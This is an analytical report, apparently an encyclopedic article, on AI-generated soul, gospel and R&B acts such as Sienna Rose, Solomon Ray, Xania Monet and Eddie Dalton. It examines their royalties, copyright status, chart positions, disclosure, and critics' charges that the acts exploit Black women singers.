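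The size of the loss depends on how much people listen to AI-generated music, not on how many songs operators upload, because a song that nobody plays takes no money from the pool. As for uploads, Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks. Frantz calculated that if every song made with Suno went onto Spotify, human music would be less than 4% of the catalogue within a year.

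Rareform Audio reports that Wu and colleagues found AI-generated music received 0.3% of Spotify's monthly royalty payments. Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025 (Spotify, 2026), so 0.3% would be about $33 million a year. A musician who earns $10,000 a year from Spotify would lose about $30 to all AI acts combined. If Rose's songs earned £104,000, her share of that $30 would be 13 cents.

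Musicians who compete directly with an AI act may lose more than average. When Spotify recommended Rose to Olivia Dean's listeners, it could have recommended an unknown human neo-soul singer instead. If ten such singers had equally shared the 35 million plays behind the BBC's estimate, each would have generated almost $14,000. Nobody knows what Rose's listeners would otherwise have heard, and some might have played more Olivia Dean.

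Wu and colleagues also found that Spotify's recommendations often link AI-generated tracks to one another, as a Reddit user had suspected in Rose's case. This may limit the harm, because some AI acts then compete for the same listeners.

### The forecast of a 25% loss by 2028

Frantz cited a study predicting that AI artists would take nearly 25% of human creators' revenue by 2028. This appears to be a December 2024 forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC, an international body of organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. PMP Strategy estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, and that AI-generated music would bring in about 20% of traditional streaming services' revenue that year.

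Two years later, streaming is far below that level. On Spotify, the share is 0.3% of payments. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks make up about a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. News coverage of Deezer's October announcement gave a higher share of listening on that service, 1% to 3%. Deezer and YouTube restrict payments for some AI-generated music, so its share of listening can overstate how much it earns.

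AI-generated music's share of Spotify's payments would have to grow about 67-fold in roughly two years to rise from 0.3% to 20% by 2028. Spotify's total payouts grew more than 10% in 2025, an increase far larger than the amount paid for AI-generated music.

These figures may be too low, since altered songs can escape detection, but undetected songs would have to be very numerous and very popular for the streaming forecast to be right. The forecast also covered other income, including income from background music for films and advertisements. That part could still turn out to be right, because streaming data doesn't show commissions that composers lose when advertisers use Suno.

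### Who owns an AI-generated recording

The operator may have only a weak legal claim to the songs. A song's words, music and recording can each have a separate copyright, and American and British law differ in how they treat these when AI generates them.

US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose only named author was a machine, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result to count as its author. People can still own what they contribute, such as lyrics or a creative arrangement of generated material.

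If Rose's operator typed a description and released the result, probably nobody owns the American copyright in the recording. If the operator wrote the lyrics, they could sue someone who copied the words but not someone who used only the guitar part. If a woman sang a demo that Suno reworked, copyright could cover any part of her performance that is still recognisable.

British law is more favourable to the operator. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright in a sound recording to its producer, meaning the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. The Act doesn't require a human performer, so an AI-generated recording probably qualifies. The producer would most likely be the person who used the music generator, although the company that built it might also have a claim.

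The Act has a similar rule for words and music that a computer generates without a human author, and protects them for 50 years. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule has much effect, because words and music must also be original, and courts usually look for originality in a human author's choices. The operator of "Into the Blue" could therefore own its copyright in the United Kingdom even if nobody owns it in the United States. In December 2024, the British government opened a consultation on whether to abolish the rule.

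Spotify can pay royalties in both places because its formula counts plays and doesn't depend on proof of copyright. Uploaders assure the distributor that they have the right to release a recording, and Spotify pays the company that delivered it. Songwriting royalties may be harder to collect because the North American royalty societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN announced in October 2025 that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not fully AI-generated ones.

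Doubtful copyright becomes a problem when somebody copies the song or wants to buy it. If someone else uploaded "Into the Blue" under a different name, Rose's operator might have to rely on Spotify's rules against duplicates instead of an American infringement claim. Kapwing reports that record companies became a little less eager to sign Xania Monet when it emerged that using Suno might have compromised the rights to her songs. Hallwood Media still signed her in a multimillion-dollar deal.

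## Solomon Ray and the other AI soul acts of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has interviewed Sienna Rose's operator, but the people behind several similar acts have talked about theirs. Christopher Townsend, who created the AI-generated gospel and soul singer Solomon Ray, has described his work in unusual detail. Ray's songs became hits in November 2025, two months before Rose's, and Christian musicians soon objected to them.

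### How Christopher Townsend made Solomon Ray

Townsend is a rapper and conservative activist from Mississippi who performs as Topher. He started the project after hearing about Xania Monet. Baptist News Global's *Do you hear what I hear* quotes him telling Billboard that he writes with ChatGPT. He gives it some lyrics and an idea for the chorus, edits the result, and pastes the finished words into Suno. Then he regenerates each section until he likes it, paying for every attempt.

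He finished the recordings with Landr, an online program for mixing and mastering, and generated pictures of the singer on the site Artlist. ChatGPT also suggested names when he asked for ones that were "biblically sound" and suited a Southern gentleman.

The first single, "Find Your Rest", came out on 20 October 2025. Townsend wrote it after a phone call with his sister, who was feeling low. Its lyrics draw on Jesus's promise of rest to the weary in the Gospel of Matthew. A five-song EP, *Faithful Soul*, followed on 7 November, and a Christmas EP a week later. Townsend said he started the Christmas EP one evening and finished and uploaded it by the next night.

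By this account the songs are AI-generated, because Suno supplied the voice and instruments, even though Townsend worked on the words and rejected many versions. His speed also helps explain Rose's catalogue. The Christmas EP had four songs, and at four songs a day one person could make 45 in under two weeks. Rose's operator took ten weeks, so one person could have released them alone.

### Solomon Ray's chart positions

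"Find Your Rest" reached No. 1 on Billboard's Gospel Digital Song Sales, which counts only paid downloads of gospel songs in the United States. On the charts dated 29 November, it peaked at No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs, which combines streams, radio play and sales, and at No. 11 on Digital Song Sales, which covers downloads in every genre. According to Apple Music's biography of the act, *Faithful Soul* reached No. 10 on Top Gospel Albums.

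On iTunes, Apple's download store, Ray had the No. 1 Christian album and the top two Christian songs at the same time. Relevant's *The Top Christian Artist on iTunes Is AI* called him the first AI act in any genre to lead both the album and song charts. Axios and Baptist News Global wrote that he had topped the Christian chart on Apple Music, Apple's streaming service, which has separate rankings. He may have led there too, or they may have confused the two services.

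Complex's *AI Gospel Artist Solomon Ray Sparks Controversy* lists a second song, "Goodbye Temptation", at No. 5 on Gospel Digital Song Sales, but Nightingale's *Christian artists slam AI 'soul singer' after song hits top spot* lists it at No. 2. The two articles may describe different weeks, or Nightingale may have confused Billboard's chart with the iTunes one.

Townsend claimed more for Ray than the charts showed. In *‘AI Does Not Have the Holy Spirit’*, Jackson quotes a post on Ray's Instagram account that called him "the biggest new voice in gospel music". The same account counted 63 radio plays, which is very few for a singer described that way. Still, the song lasted, and Billboard ranked it 22nd among gospel songs for the whole of its 2026 chart year. That chart also counts streams and radio, so a brief burst of downloads would be unlikely to place a song that high.

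### The objections of Christian musicians

Forrest Frank, a successful Christian pop singer, posted a video asking listeners to consider whether they wanted this music. Relevant reported that he objected because AI lacks the Holy Spirit, and that he found it "really weird" for people to open their spirits to something without a spirit. Frank had just released a Christmas single and was competing with Ray in the charts, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

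Other Christian singers were less certain. Colton Dixon said AI could speed up a tedious process but could also become a crutch for people who should seek inspiration from God. The worship singer Phil Wickham thought AI should at most be a tool for musicians.

A different objection concerned testimony, the practice of telling other believers what God has done in one's life. Responding to Frank's video, the influencer April Orgill said a song affected her less if nobody behind it had struggled with a real problem and found peace. Axios' *Synthetic soul* (2025) quotes Chris Hope, a minister who advises churches, making a similar point. He did not object to electronics in church music, but asked what people were listening to if there was no authentic witness.

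Townsend replied that the music was an extension of his creativity, and that a Christian had inspired it even if no Christian performed it. He accused Frank of "gatekeeping" and asked who Frank was to decide what God would use to reach people. In a comment from Ray's account, Townsend argued that AI was one more instrument and that people should judge the songs by whether they brought listeners closer to God.

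His reply deals better with Frank's objection than with Orgill's. A piano has no Holy Spirit in it either, and churches that use one rely on the faith of the people writing and playing. Peacock reports in *AI Music Tops Christian iTunes Charts, Popular CCM Artists Respond* that one of Frank's followers asked whether it would make a difference if a devout Christian had chosen the lyrics. Orgill's objection is harder to answer, because testimony depends on who is speaking. Townsend could say that his sister's troubles were real, but a listener who believed that the man in the fedora had lived through them was mistaken.

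Whether listeners believed Solomon Ray was a person depended on where they found him. Christianity Today's *The Current No. 1 Christian Artist Has No Soul* (2025) reports that Ray's Facebook page described him as "AI Voice/Mississippi Soul" and that an Instagram video had a small "AI info" notice. His Spotify profile, however, called him a "Mississippi-made soul singer". Some of Frank's followers were shocked to learn that Ray wasn't a person.

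The success also caused trouble for a human musician named Solomon Ray, who leads worship at a church in Montana and had just released an album and a Christmas single. Friends texted him about how fast his music was climbing the charts. He told Christianity Today that he could tell the other Ray was AI from something in the high frequencies of the voice, but that most listeners wouldn't notice.

### Xania Monet and Enlly Blue

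Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet and designer from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for the R&B act Xania Monet and uses Suno to turn them into songs. In autumn 2025, Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at No. 30 and reached No. 1 on R&B Digital Song Sales, according to 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future*. CNN reported in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut* that Billboard called Monet the first known AI artist to get enough airplay to enter one of its radio charts.

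The No. 30 position is arguably the more impressive of the two. Fans can push a song up a sales chart by buying it, but it reaches an airplay chart only if radio stations choose to play it repeatedly.

92Q reports that Monet's catalogue has had more than 44 million US streams and earned roughly $52,000, or about a tenth of a cent per stream. At the $0.004 average used to estimate Rose's income, 44 million streams would bring in about $176,000. 92Q's stream count and revenue figure probably cover different periods.

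The value of her contract with the record company Hallwood Media is also unclear. Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026) reports a deal worth around $3 million, while TechRound describes a "$3 million bidding war" that led to a multimillion-dollar deal. The $3 million may therefore have been a bid rather than the amount Jones accepted. Either way, it was more than 50 times the reported revenue, so Hallwood was paying for the success it expected Monet to have. She was still prominent a year later, with five nominations at the first AI Music Awards in November 2026.

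Enlly Blue, a blues act by the songwriter Thong Viet, did much less well on the charts. Vice's *At least one AI-generated artist has appeared on the Billboard charts* lists a debut at No. 44 on Billboard's Emerging Artists chart in October 2025, and a No. 15 on Rock Digital Song Sales for "Through My Soul". One of the act's songs had passed ten million plays by the time Ohio University published *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025). Yet Enlly Blue came first in Kapwing's ranking of AI acts by estimated Spotify earnings, so chart positions are evidently a poor guide to what these acts earn.

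### Eddie Dalton and IngaRose

Eddie Dalton is an AI-generated, white-haired blues and soul singer in the style of Otis Redding, created by Dallas Little of Greenville, South Carolina. On 27 March 2026, Showbiz411's *AI Generated Singer — Not a Real Person — “Eddie Dalton” Hits Number 1* (2026) reported that Dalton had the No. 1 song on iTunes and two others in the top ten. The No. 1 song, "Another Day Old", stayed there for nearly a week, according to The Washington Times (2026). At one point, 11 Dalton songs were on the iTunes chart.

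Little denies that his company, Crunchy Records, is a content farm. He says he writes the songs, that every video on social media carries a clear AI notice, and that many listeners know what they are hearing and enjoy it. Spotify credits him as composer and producer.

IngaRose's R&B song "Celebrate Me" came out on 31 March, spread on TikTok and was No. 1 on both the US and global iTunes charts by 17 April, as Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reported. According to her Instagram page, people wrote the lyrics, and the arrangement and stems (the separate tracks for each instrument or voice) were "refined using Suno". That could describe an AI-assisted song, but no human singer has appeared.

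Many later articles also name Little as IngaRose's creator, which is possible but not established. They rely on *iTunes Gamed Again with Another AI Singer at Number 1*, in which Friedman (2026) wrote only that she was "quite possibly" Little's work. A later article on the same site, Showbiz411's *More AI Fake Songs, Singers Hit iTunes Chart* (2026), counted ten places in the iTunes Top 100 held by IngaRose, Dalton and three other acts, and linked them to Little because of their similar "signature". This is weak evidence because two strangers who both use Suno could easily produce similar songs. "Celebrate Me" also came out through a company called Myers Music, not Crunchy Records.

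The song still had an audience in August, when the singer and actress Bette Midler attacked it on Instagram. Lindsay (2026), in *Bette Midler Flames Chart-Topping AI Song as 'Cultural Genocide'*, reports that she said a machine had stolen every riff and phrase from human artists. She also called the song "a good song".

### What "chart-topping" means

The songs that reached No. 1 did so on charts that count paid downloads, which few people still buy. The three Dalton songs in the iTunes top ten sold about 6,900 copies combined in one week, according to figures from the data company Luminate cited in ARY News' *Eddie Dalton*.

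Human hits don't sell many downloads either. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", the No. 1 song on Billboard's main singles chart, the Hot 100, was selling about 6,000 copies a week. The Hot 100 also counts streams and radio play, which put Langley at No. 1 and which Dalton largely lacked.

Such small numbers make a download chart cheap to manipulate. An operator who buys 2,300 copies of a song at $1.29 each spends $2,967, but loses only about $890 if 70% of the money comes back as royalties. Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* points out that nobody can make a profit this way, so it would be a form of advertising. Showbiz411 (2026) wondered whether somebody was doing this for Dalton, because his songs seemed to have no streaming audience. There is no proof of this, and Luminate counted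 525,000 streams for the three songs in the same week, so they had some listeners.

Dalton's "Another Day Old" reached No. 2 on the UK's Official Singles Sales Chart, which excludes streaming. Newspapers mistakenly reported that it was No. 2 on the main singles chart, where it didn't make the Top 100 that week. The song had received 1.73 million Spotify plays worldwide since its release, while the main chart's No. 2, by Bella Kay, received 4.1 million in the UK that week.

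| Act | Who is behind it | Was AI use disclosed? | Chart and peak | What the chart counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sienna Rose | Unknown | No | Viral 50 (US), three songs, positions unpublished | Recent growth in plays, sharing and new listeners |
| Solomon Ray | Christopher Townsend | On Facebook and Instagram, but not in his 2025 Spotify biography | Gospel Digital Song Sales, No. 1 | Paid downloads of gospel songs |
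| | | | Hot Gospel Songs, No. 3 | Streams, radio play and sales |
| Xania Monet | Telisha Jones | Yes, Jones has discussed it publicly | R&B Digital Song Sales, No. 1 | Paid downloads of R&B songs |
| | | | Adult R&B Airplay, No. 30 | Plays on adult R&B radio stations |
| Eddie Dalton | Dallas Little | On social media videos, according to Little | iTunes, No. 1 | Recent downloads from Apple's store |
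| IngaRose | Unconfirmed, possibly Dallas Little | Instagram page mentions Suno | iTunes (US and global), No. 1 | Recent downloads from Apple's store |
| Enlly Blue | Thong Viet | Unclear | Rock Digital Song Sales, No. 15 | Paid downloads of rock songs |

The table omits Rose's peak position because none of the coverage gives one. TechRadar's phrase "nearly topping" suggests a place close to the top but below No. 1. Having three songs in the Viral 50 only means that the best of them reached No. 48 or higher. Spotify has since retired the charts, but a saved copy from mid-January could show the exact position.

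Two months earlier, the AI act Breaking Rust topped the US Viral 50 with its country song "Walk My Walk", as the journalist Megan Townsend (2025) reported in *AI-generated track hits number one in Billboard US singles chart*. Her headline refers to a different chart, Country Digital Song Sales, where the song was also No. 1.

Ray, Monet, Dalton and IngaRose can therefore be called "chart-topping" only if the chart is named, and present evidence doesn't support using the term for Rose. Yet she probably had more listeners than most of them. "Into the Blue" was getting about a million plays a week worldwide in February, roughly twice what Luminate counted for Dalton's three hits together. Luminate's figure may cover only the United States, which would make the gap smaller. Barring AI-generated songs from the charts, as some have called for, would affect downloads and radio, but Rose found her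 audience mostly through Spotify's recommendations.

### Whether disclosure made a difference

Like Rose's operator, the people behind The Velvet Sundown, a 1970s-style rock band, said nothing about AI at first. The band gained more than a million monthly listeners in the summer of 2025 before its Spotify biography was changed to admit that it was a "synthetic music project". During the controversy, a man calling himself Andrew Frelon posed as the band's spokesman and later admitted the hoax. A similar impostor could be running the siennarosely accounts.

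It is unclear whether acts that disclose AI do worse, but at first sight Rose benefited from not disclosing it. She had around four million monthly listeners at her peak, compared with nearly 485,000 for Dalton in the spring of 2026 and more than 700,000 for Ray in December 2025 (Pollok, 2025, *AI artist tops Christian charts, prompting backlash*).

Rose's audience kept growing for a month after the press reported that she was probably AI, and Ray's also grew after Frank's video. Ray had 324,000 monthly listeners when Christianity Today wrote about the dispute on 21 November, and more than twice as many five weeks later. His Christmas songs must have helped, and the dispute may have too. Townsend used it for promotion. American Songwriter's *Forrest Frank Speaks Out After AI-Generated Song Tops the Gospel Chart* quotes a post in which he told followers that every critique "only pushed the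 message further".

A more basic problem with the comparison is that most of the disclosure happened on social media, so it didn't reach many of these acts' listeners. Someone who heard "Find Your Rest" through autoplay on Spotify would have seen a biography of a Mississippi soul singer and learned no more about the song's origins than Olivia Dean's fans learned about Rose's.

They also differ in genre, timing and promotion, and we know about them only because they succeeded. Thousands of other operators have released soul songs with or without mentioning AI, and almost nobody has heard them. If disclosure ruined most acts but not all, the famous cases would look the same. A better test would follow many AI acts before and after a notice appeared on their Spotify profiles, and compare them with similar acts without one.

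Disclosure let Jones appear on television and sign with Hallwood under her own name, and it let Townsend answer Frank in public. Rose's operator could have signed a contract privately, but couldn't have defended the songs without ending the pretence that a woman named Sienna Rose was singing them. Creators can admit to using AI and still stay anonymous, though. The unnamed creator of Slime Dot, a rap and R&B act from Las Vegas with six nominations at the AI Music Awards, openly presents it as a digital character. According to Viply, GQ South Africa wrote about Slime Dot as a real artist in May 2026 and had to add a correction.

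## The charge that AI soul singers exploit Black women vocalists

In March 2026, the poet and critic Kadish Morris asked in the British outlet The Nerve whether Sienna Rose was "really Black". African American communities created soul and R&B while facing oppression, Morris wrote, and it was "maddening" to see the genres turned into "mere code". Singers and scholars have made related complaints about Rose and similar acts. Together, these add up to an argument with four claims:

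1. The sound of an act like Rose comes largely from recordings by Black women.
2. Companies trained music generators on those recordings without asking or paying the singers.
3. The operator gave the act a Black woman's face because it would sell.
4. The act competes for listeners with the singers it imitates.

If all four are true, somebody is making money from Black women's work and appearance and sharing none of it with them.

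### Whose sound it is

Rose's neo-soul sound seems to come largely, but not entirely, from Black women. Erykah Badu, Lauryn Hill and Jill Scott made some of the genre's best-known albums, though men such as D'Angelo also shaped it. Listeners compared Rose to two later Black singers, Alicia Keys and Olivia Dean, but also to Norah Jones, who isn't Black.

TheGrio (2026), which covers Black news and culture, argues that details such as a rasp, a vocal run or "a churchy background harmony" carry "lineage" in R&B. Singers pick up these details from other people, often in church, but a music generator can produce them for someone who has never heard of those people.

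An AI music generator learns patterns from recordings instead of pasting pieces of them together, so Morris's description of many AI-generated songs as "patchworks" of real ones is misleading. For the same reason, nobody can trace a phrase in "Into the Blue" to a particular singer. But a generator can only learn what a neo-soul voice sounds like from recordings of such voices, and many famous neo-soul singers are Black women.

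Suno has used this kind of resemblance in its own advertising. An 85-second clip showed the R&B singer Mary J. Blige in a studio, apparently praising an AI-generated track. Paul (2026), in *Suno Pulls R&B's Mary J. Blige's AI Ad After Unauthorized Deal*, writes that the track recalled Blige's own music from the 1990s and 2000s. Suno withdrew the clip in September. It said that the person who had approved it was not her official representative and that Blige was "uncomfortable", according to Catlin (2026), in *Wait, Does Mary J. Blige Actually Hate AI?*

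One objection is that human singers also learn by imitation. YAMS The Playlist's *The AI Gold Rush* gives the examples of Prince, who studied James Brown, and Beyoncé, who has cited Michael Jackson. Critics reply that a program imitates on a scale no person could match. Someone who spends years studying Erykah Badu ends up with one voice and one career, while thousands of people can use a trained generator at once.

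Morris's own reply is about credit. Hip-hop producers sample old soul records, putting pieces of them into new songs, which Morris sees as a form of homage. The influences behind an AI-generated song are much harder to trace. But sampling was often less fair than this suggests. Clyde Stubblefield received almost nothing for his drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", one of the most sampled in history. Still, people know that he played it, and could have paid him.

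The rapper and music scholar Enongo Lumumba-Kasongo, who performs as Sammus, raised the same problem in Science Friday's *Rapper And Scholar Sammus Confronts AI In Hip-Hop* (2023). She said AI can create "a rapper from nowhere" and worried that "there's no way to account for credit in this system".

Copyright doesn't help the singers much, because it protects songs and recordings, not styles. American law lets anyone with the right to use a song closely imitate another singer's recording of it. This is a good argument that Rose's sound alone doesn't infringe copyright, but it doesn't answer the moral complaint, which is partly about how little the law protects. In 1955, the Black R&B singer LaVern Baker asked her congressman for a law against copying arrangements, after the white singer Georgia Gibbs had a bigger pop hit with a nearly identical version of Baker's "Tweedle Dee".

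### Training without permission

In June 2026, the R&B singer SZA found 238 of her songs in The Atlantic's search tool for music datasets available to AI developers. The tool covers four datasets with more than 21 million songs, according to Hot Press' *SZA calls out AI music after finding out her songs were used* (2026). InterSpace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* reports that the people who compiled three of them took audio from Spotify and YouTube, and that companies including Google and Stability AI have used the datasets.

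The number is imprecise because the tool lists some songs more than once, and its page warns that developers haven't necessarily trained on every track in the results. SZA had released only two studio albums by January 2026, so the total probably includes duplicates, although TheGrio reports that she thought some of the songs were unreleased.

Suno's 2024 admission that it trained on nearly all the decent-quality music online is better evidence, because that music must include recordings by most famous Black women singers. Suno argued that the training was fair use and so needed no permission.

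Nobody has publicly identified the program behind Rose's songs, so the link to her is an inference. The operator could in theory have used a generator trained only on music whose owners allowed it. Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open on openly licensed recordings, for example, but that model can't produce realistic singing. A program that could make "Into the Blue" in autumn 2025 had very probably been trained on recordings of singers who had not agreed to it.

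### The reason for the new face

Morris found it "very telling" that the operator replaced the white redhead with a Black woman when the first version "wasn't gaining enough traction". The order of the pictures is well documented, but the motive is a guess based on that order, and no listening figures for the redhead's albums support it.

Since the music changed too, the operator may have decided to make soul and then picked a face that listeners would expect. That would still be a commercial reason, as critics could point out. Amy Winehouse and Adele sold millions of soul records, so the operator didn't have to drop the redhead to make soul. The operator probably thought a Black woman would make the songs more convincing, whether or not the earlier version had failed.

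Whether it worked is another matter, since people who heard Rose through autoplay may never have looked at her picture.

The singer Victoria Monét has a more personal complaint about Xania Monet, the AI act for which Telisha Jones writes the lyrics. According to Face2Face Africa, Monét told Vanity Fair that it was hard to believe nobody had used her name in a prompt. A friend had asked ChatGPT for a picture of "Victoria Monét making tacos", and the woman it showed looked unsettlingly like Xania Monet. A resemblance between two AI-generated pictures doesn't show what Jones typed. Monét also objected to the similar names, which could confuse fans regardless of the prompt.

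### Who loses listeners

In an interview with Spanos, *SZA Spills*, SZA complained about AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only just become famous: "She can't even collect the streams." These covers compete with Dean for listeners who want to hear her songs. Rose's songs are less direct substitutes because they have their own melodies and lyrics.

Dean became much more popular during the months when Spotify was recommending Rose to Dean's listeners, so Rose probably didn't do her serious harm. Rose is more likely to have hurt little-known neo-soul singers whom Spotify might have recommended instead. LaineyGossip's writer sympathized with buskers, who work every day without "even a sliver" of Rose's success.

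This complicates the argument, because the singers whose work most influenced the generator are probably not the ones losing listeners. Badu and Keys have long careers and many recordings for a program to learn from, while an unknown singer may have only a few. Critics can answer that both groups are mostly Black women. ByBlacks, a Canadian magazine, makes the argument about Black artists in general, saying that companies train on their work and then replace them with "passable knockoffs" that nobody has to pay.

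Session singers, who perform on other people's records, face a more immediate threat. *SZA Slams ‘Disgusting’ Artists Using AI* quotes the producer Diplo as saying in April, "I can get the best voice from AI". He said he no longer needed human voices for his tracks. His remark doesn't show how many singers have lost work, but it does show that they face competition from AI outside streaming too.

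### What "digital blackface" means

In a ByBlacks article that mentions Rose, jazz-trained singer Lala Noel called AI soul acts "a modern day minstrel scene". In minstrel shows, which were popular in 19th-century America, white performers darkened their faces and caricatured Black people. To Noel, the AI acts sound like white people's idea of what a Black person would say or do.

The online version is usually called digital blackface. *A Look into Digital Blackface, Culture Vultures, & How to Read Racism* (2021) traces the term to Joshua Lumpkin Green's 2006 master's thesis on how digital media repackaged the image of Black men. The scholar Lauren Michele Jackson popularized the term in a 2017 Teen Vogue essay that discussed white people who post GIFs of Black people to express exaggerated emotions.

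Most definitions of digital blackface depend on who is doing it. The Media Manipulation Casebook, a research project on online deception, defines it as the use of signs of Black online culture "by non-black people for the purpose of deception, manipulation, or exploitation". Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) similarly describes it as a non-Black person creating a Black or brown character online to gain social currency, such as likes. The critic Kemi-Olivia Alemoru, in *AI rappers, digital Blackface and the death of creativity*, defines it as benefiting from closeness to Blackness without having to be Black or hire a Black person.

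Rose fits much of these definitions. The operator presented an invented Black woman as a real singer and apparently earned royalties from her songs. But Rose is strictly digital blackface only if the operator isn't Black, and nobody knows the operator's race. The redheaded version doesn't settle the question, because a Black operator could also have chosen a white face for acoustic guitar songs.

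Some critics have used the term without knowing the creator's race. Branch (2023), in *The "Digital Blackface" Artist Competing for a Grammy*, applied it to Ghostwriter, an anonymous musician who released a song with AI clones of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. This approach has some merit, because Alemoru points out that technology hides the race of people behind seemingly Black accounts, and a definition that requires proof of race lets creators avoid the label by staying anonymous. But without any condition about race, the term would also cover the very different case of a Black woman who makes an AI singer in her own likeness.

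Caricature is another possible test. The writer Vann Newkirk, whom Branch quotes, said that "cartoonish" speech often gave fake Black accounts away. SZA similarly described AI music to Spanos as "weird, stereotypical struggle music". Rose's songs don't fit this description well. They have titles like "The Shape of Tenderness", and the usual complaint is that they are bland.

In *The truth about digital blackface*, the philosopher Nicholas Whittaker thinks that the usual theories of digital blackface, including those based on cultural appropriation, rest on "bad philosophy". Whittaker is discussing memes, and finds the worldwide use of Black faces to express feelings troubling but potentially positive. Even if that is right about memes, it does little to defend Rose's operator, because a person who shares a funny picture of a real woman isn't usually pretending that she is someone else or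 collecting royalties in her name.

The term "digital blackface" is still spreading. In November 2026, Hill reported in *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* that critics had used it against the company, whose lifelike avatar copies the expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman.

### FN Meka, the virtual rapper Capitol dropped

Critics often mention FN Meka, a computer-animated rapper with face tattoos and green hair. Capitol Records signed him in August 2022, when he had more than ten million followers on TikTok. His single "Florida Water", with the rapper Gunna, came out on 12 August, according to Hearing's *Capitol Records forced to drop its artificial-intelligence-created rapper after just one week* (2022).

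People soon found an older post with an image of a police officer beating FN Meka in a jail cell because he wouldn't "snitch", and older songs with the N-word in their lyrics. On 23 August, the activist group Industry Blackout published an open letter calling him "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes". Capitol dropped him the same day and apologised for signing the project "without asking enough questions about equity and the creative process behind it".

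The letter also contrasted the virtual rapper, which would never face charges, with Gunna, who was in jail. In a passage quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it claimed he was there "for rapping the same type of lyrics this robot mimics". That was an exaggeration, since prosecutors were using lyrics as one piece of evidence in a larger case.

FN Meka was less artificial than his makers had claimed. Rolling Stone India's *So What the Hell Was FN Meka, Anyway?* reports that Kyle the Hooligan, a Black rapper from Houston, said he had created the first three songs. "It wasn't no AI—it was my voice, pitched up," he said. Factory New, the company behind the character, had promised him a share but never paid him. Its co-founder Anthony Martini then admitted that Black people had always written and performed the vocals. He said his earlier statements were meant to "create intrigue".

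The case is in some ways a clearer example of exploitation than Rose's, because a named performer said he was cheated. Alemoru also identifies the two men behind the character as white and Asian, which fits the usual definition of digital blackface. But the case shows less about what a music generator takes from singers, because the songs used a man's own voice.

Martini argued that virtual characters could be "a true equalizer" for artists who miss out because of prejudice. Kyle's experience is a good reason to doubt that, at least when someone else owns the character.

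The protest worked because Capitol had a reputation to protect and could end the project with one announcement. Rose's critics have had no such target, because her operator is hidden and the two smaller companies connected with her name have said little. Her pictures also contain nothing as plainly offensive as the jail scene.

### Black creators who use the same programs

Several AI acts with Black personas, including Xania Monet and the gospel singer Solomon Ray, have Black creators. Telisha Jones, who created Xania Monet, had been writing poetry for a long time before she used Suno to turn her words into songs with vocals, one of which reached R&B radio. For someone like her, the program offers a way into a business that might otherwise have ignored her.

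In a TikTok video from September 2025, quoted in 96.1 KISS's *Kehlani Criticizes A.I. Artist Xania Monet’s $3 Million Record Deal* (2025), the R&B singer Kehlani complained that an AI artist had signed a multimillion-dollar deal although "the person is doing none of the work". Kehlani also said that nothing could ever justify the use of AI, "especially not AI in the creative arts".

The phrase "none of the work" is unfair to Jones, who writes the lyrics. VICE reports that she also stresses that she owns all the rights to the music. But writing the lyrics doesn't address the complaint about the voice. If Suno was trained on the singing of Black women who never agreed to it, those women are in the same position whether the user is Black or white. Jones's best reply is that she didn't choose the training data and isn't pretending to be somebody else.

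Timbaland, a Black producer who has worked with many R&B stars, is harder to defend, and his case suggests that Black users of AI can also take other musicians' work. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) describes a demonstration in which he fed a beat by the producer K Fresh Music into Suno, without asking K Fresh, and got back a close copy. He gave the demonstration around the time he announced an AI act called TaTa.

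*The Rise of Digital Misogynoir-Face* (2022), a University of Washington master's thesis, extends the idea of blackface to Black men who parody Black women, such as Tyler Perry in his Madea films. "Misogynoir" means prejudice aimed specifically at Black women. If a Black man runs Rose, this would be the closer comparison, though the thesis is about comedy and Rose's songs are meant seriously.

Other Black musicians see AI as a new instrument. Catlin quotes the producer Dr. Dre, who said that opponents of AI sounded like people who "would have been against the drum machine when it came out". The comparison has some merit, because some drummers did lose work to drum machines. But drum machines weren't trained on millions of drummers' recordings, and nobody presented one as a person with a face and a childhood. Phill Wade, a Black comedian and singer from Houston who makes jingles with Suno,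 told the Defender Network that people could "either be inspired, or you can be jealous".

### Whether AI acts are more often Black

SZA told Spanos that AI was affecting Black music "disproportionately". In June she went further and wrote, "I AINT HEARD A WHITE AI SONG YET", according to Bolies in *SZA criticizes artists using AI music generators*. Morris also noticed that many successful AI artists were "Black" acts making Black music.

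Nobody appears to have published a count that would test this, by genre or by the race of the persona. AI acts have also succeeded in other genres, including the country act Breaking Rust, which DW mentions alongside Xania Monet, and the rock band The Velvet Sundown.

The available lists of suspected AI acts are hard to interpret. The Heights, a student newspaper at Boston College, found Imani Dawn, Aurora Lane and other suspected AI acts on Rose's "Fans Also Like" page. Spotify puts similar artists on that page, so a soul singer's list would contain mostly soul singers even if AI country music were far more common. Branch's evidence is suggestive but concerns only one musician. Ghostwriter, Branch noted, had used the voices of several Black rappers and singers but hadn't yet released anything with Grimes, a white singer who had invited people to use hers.

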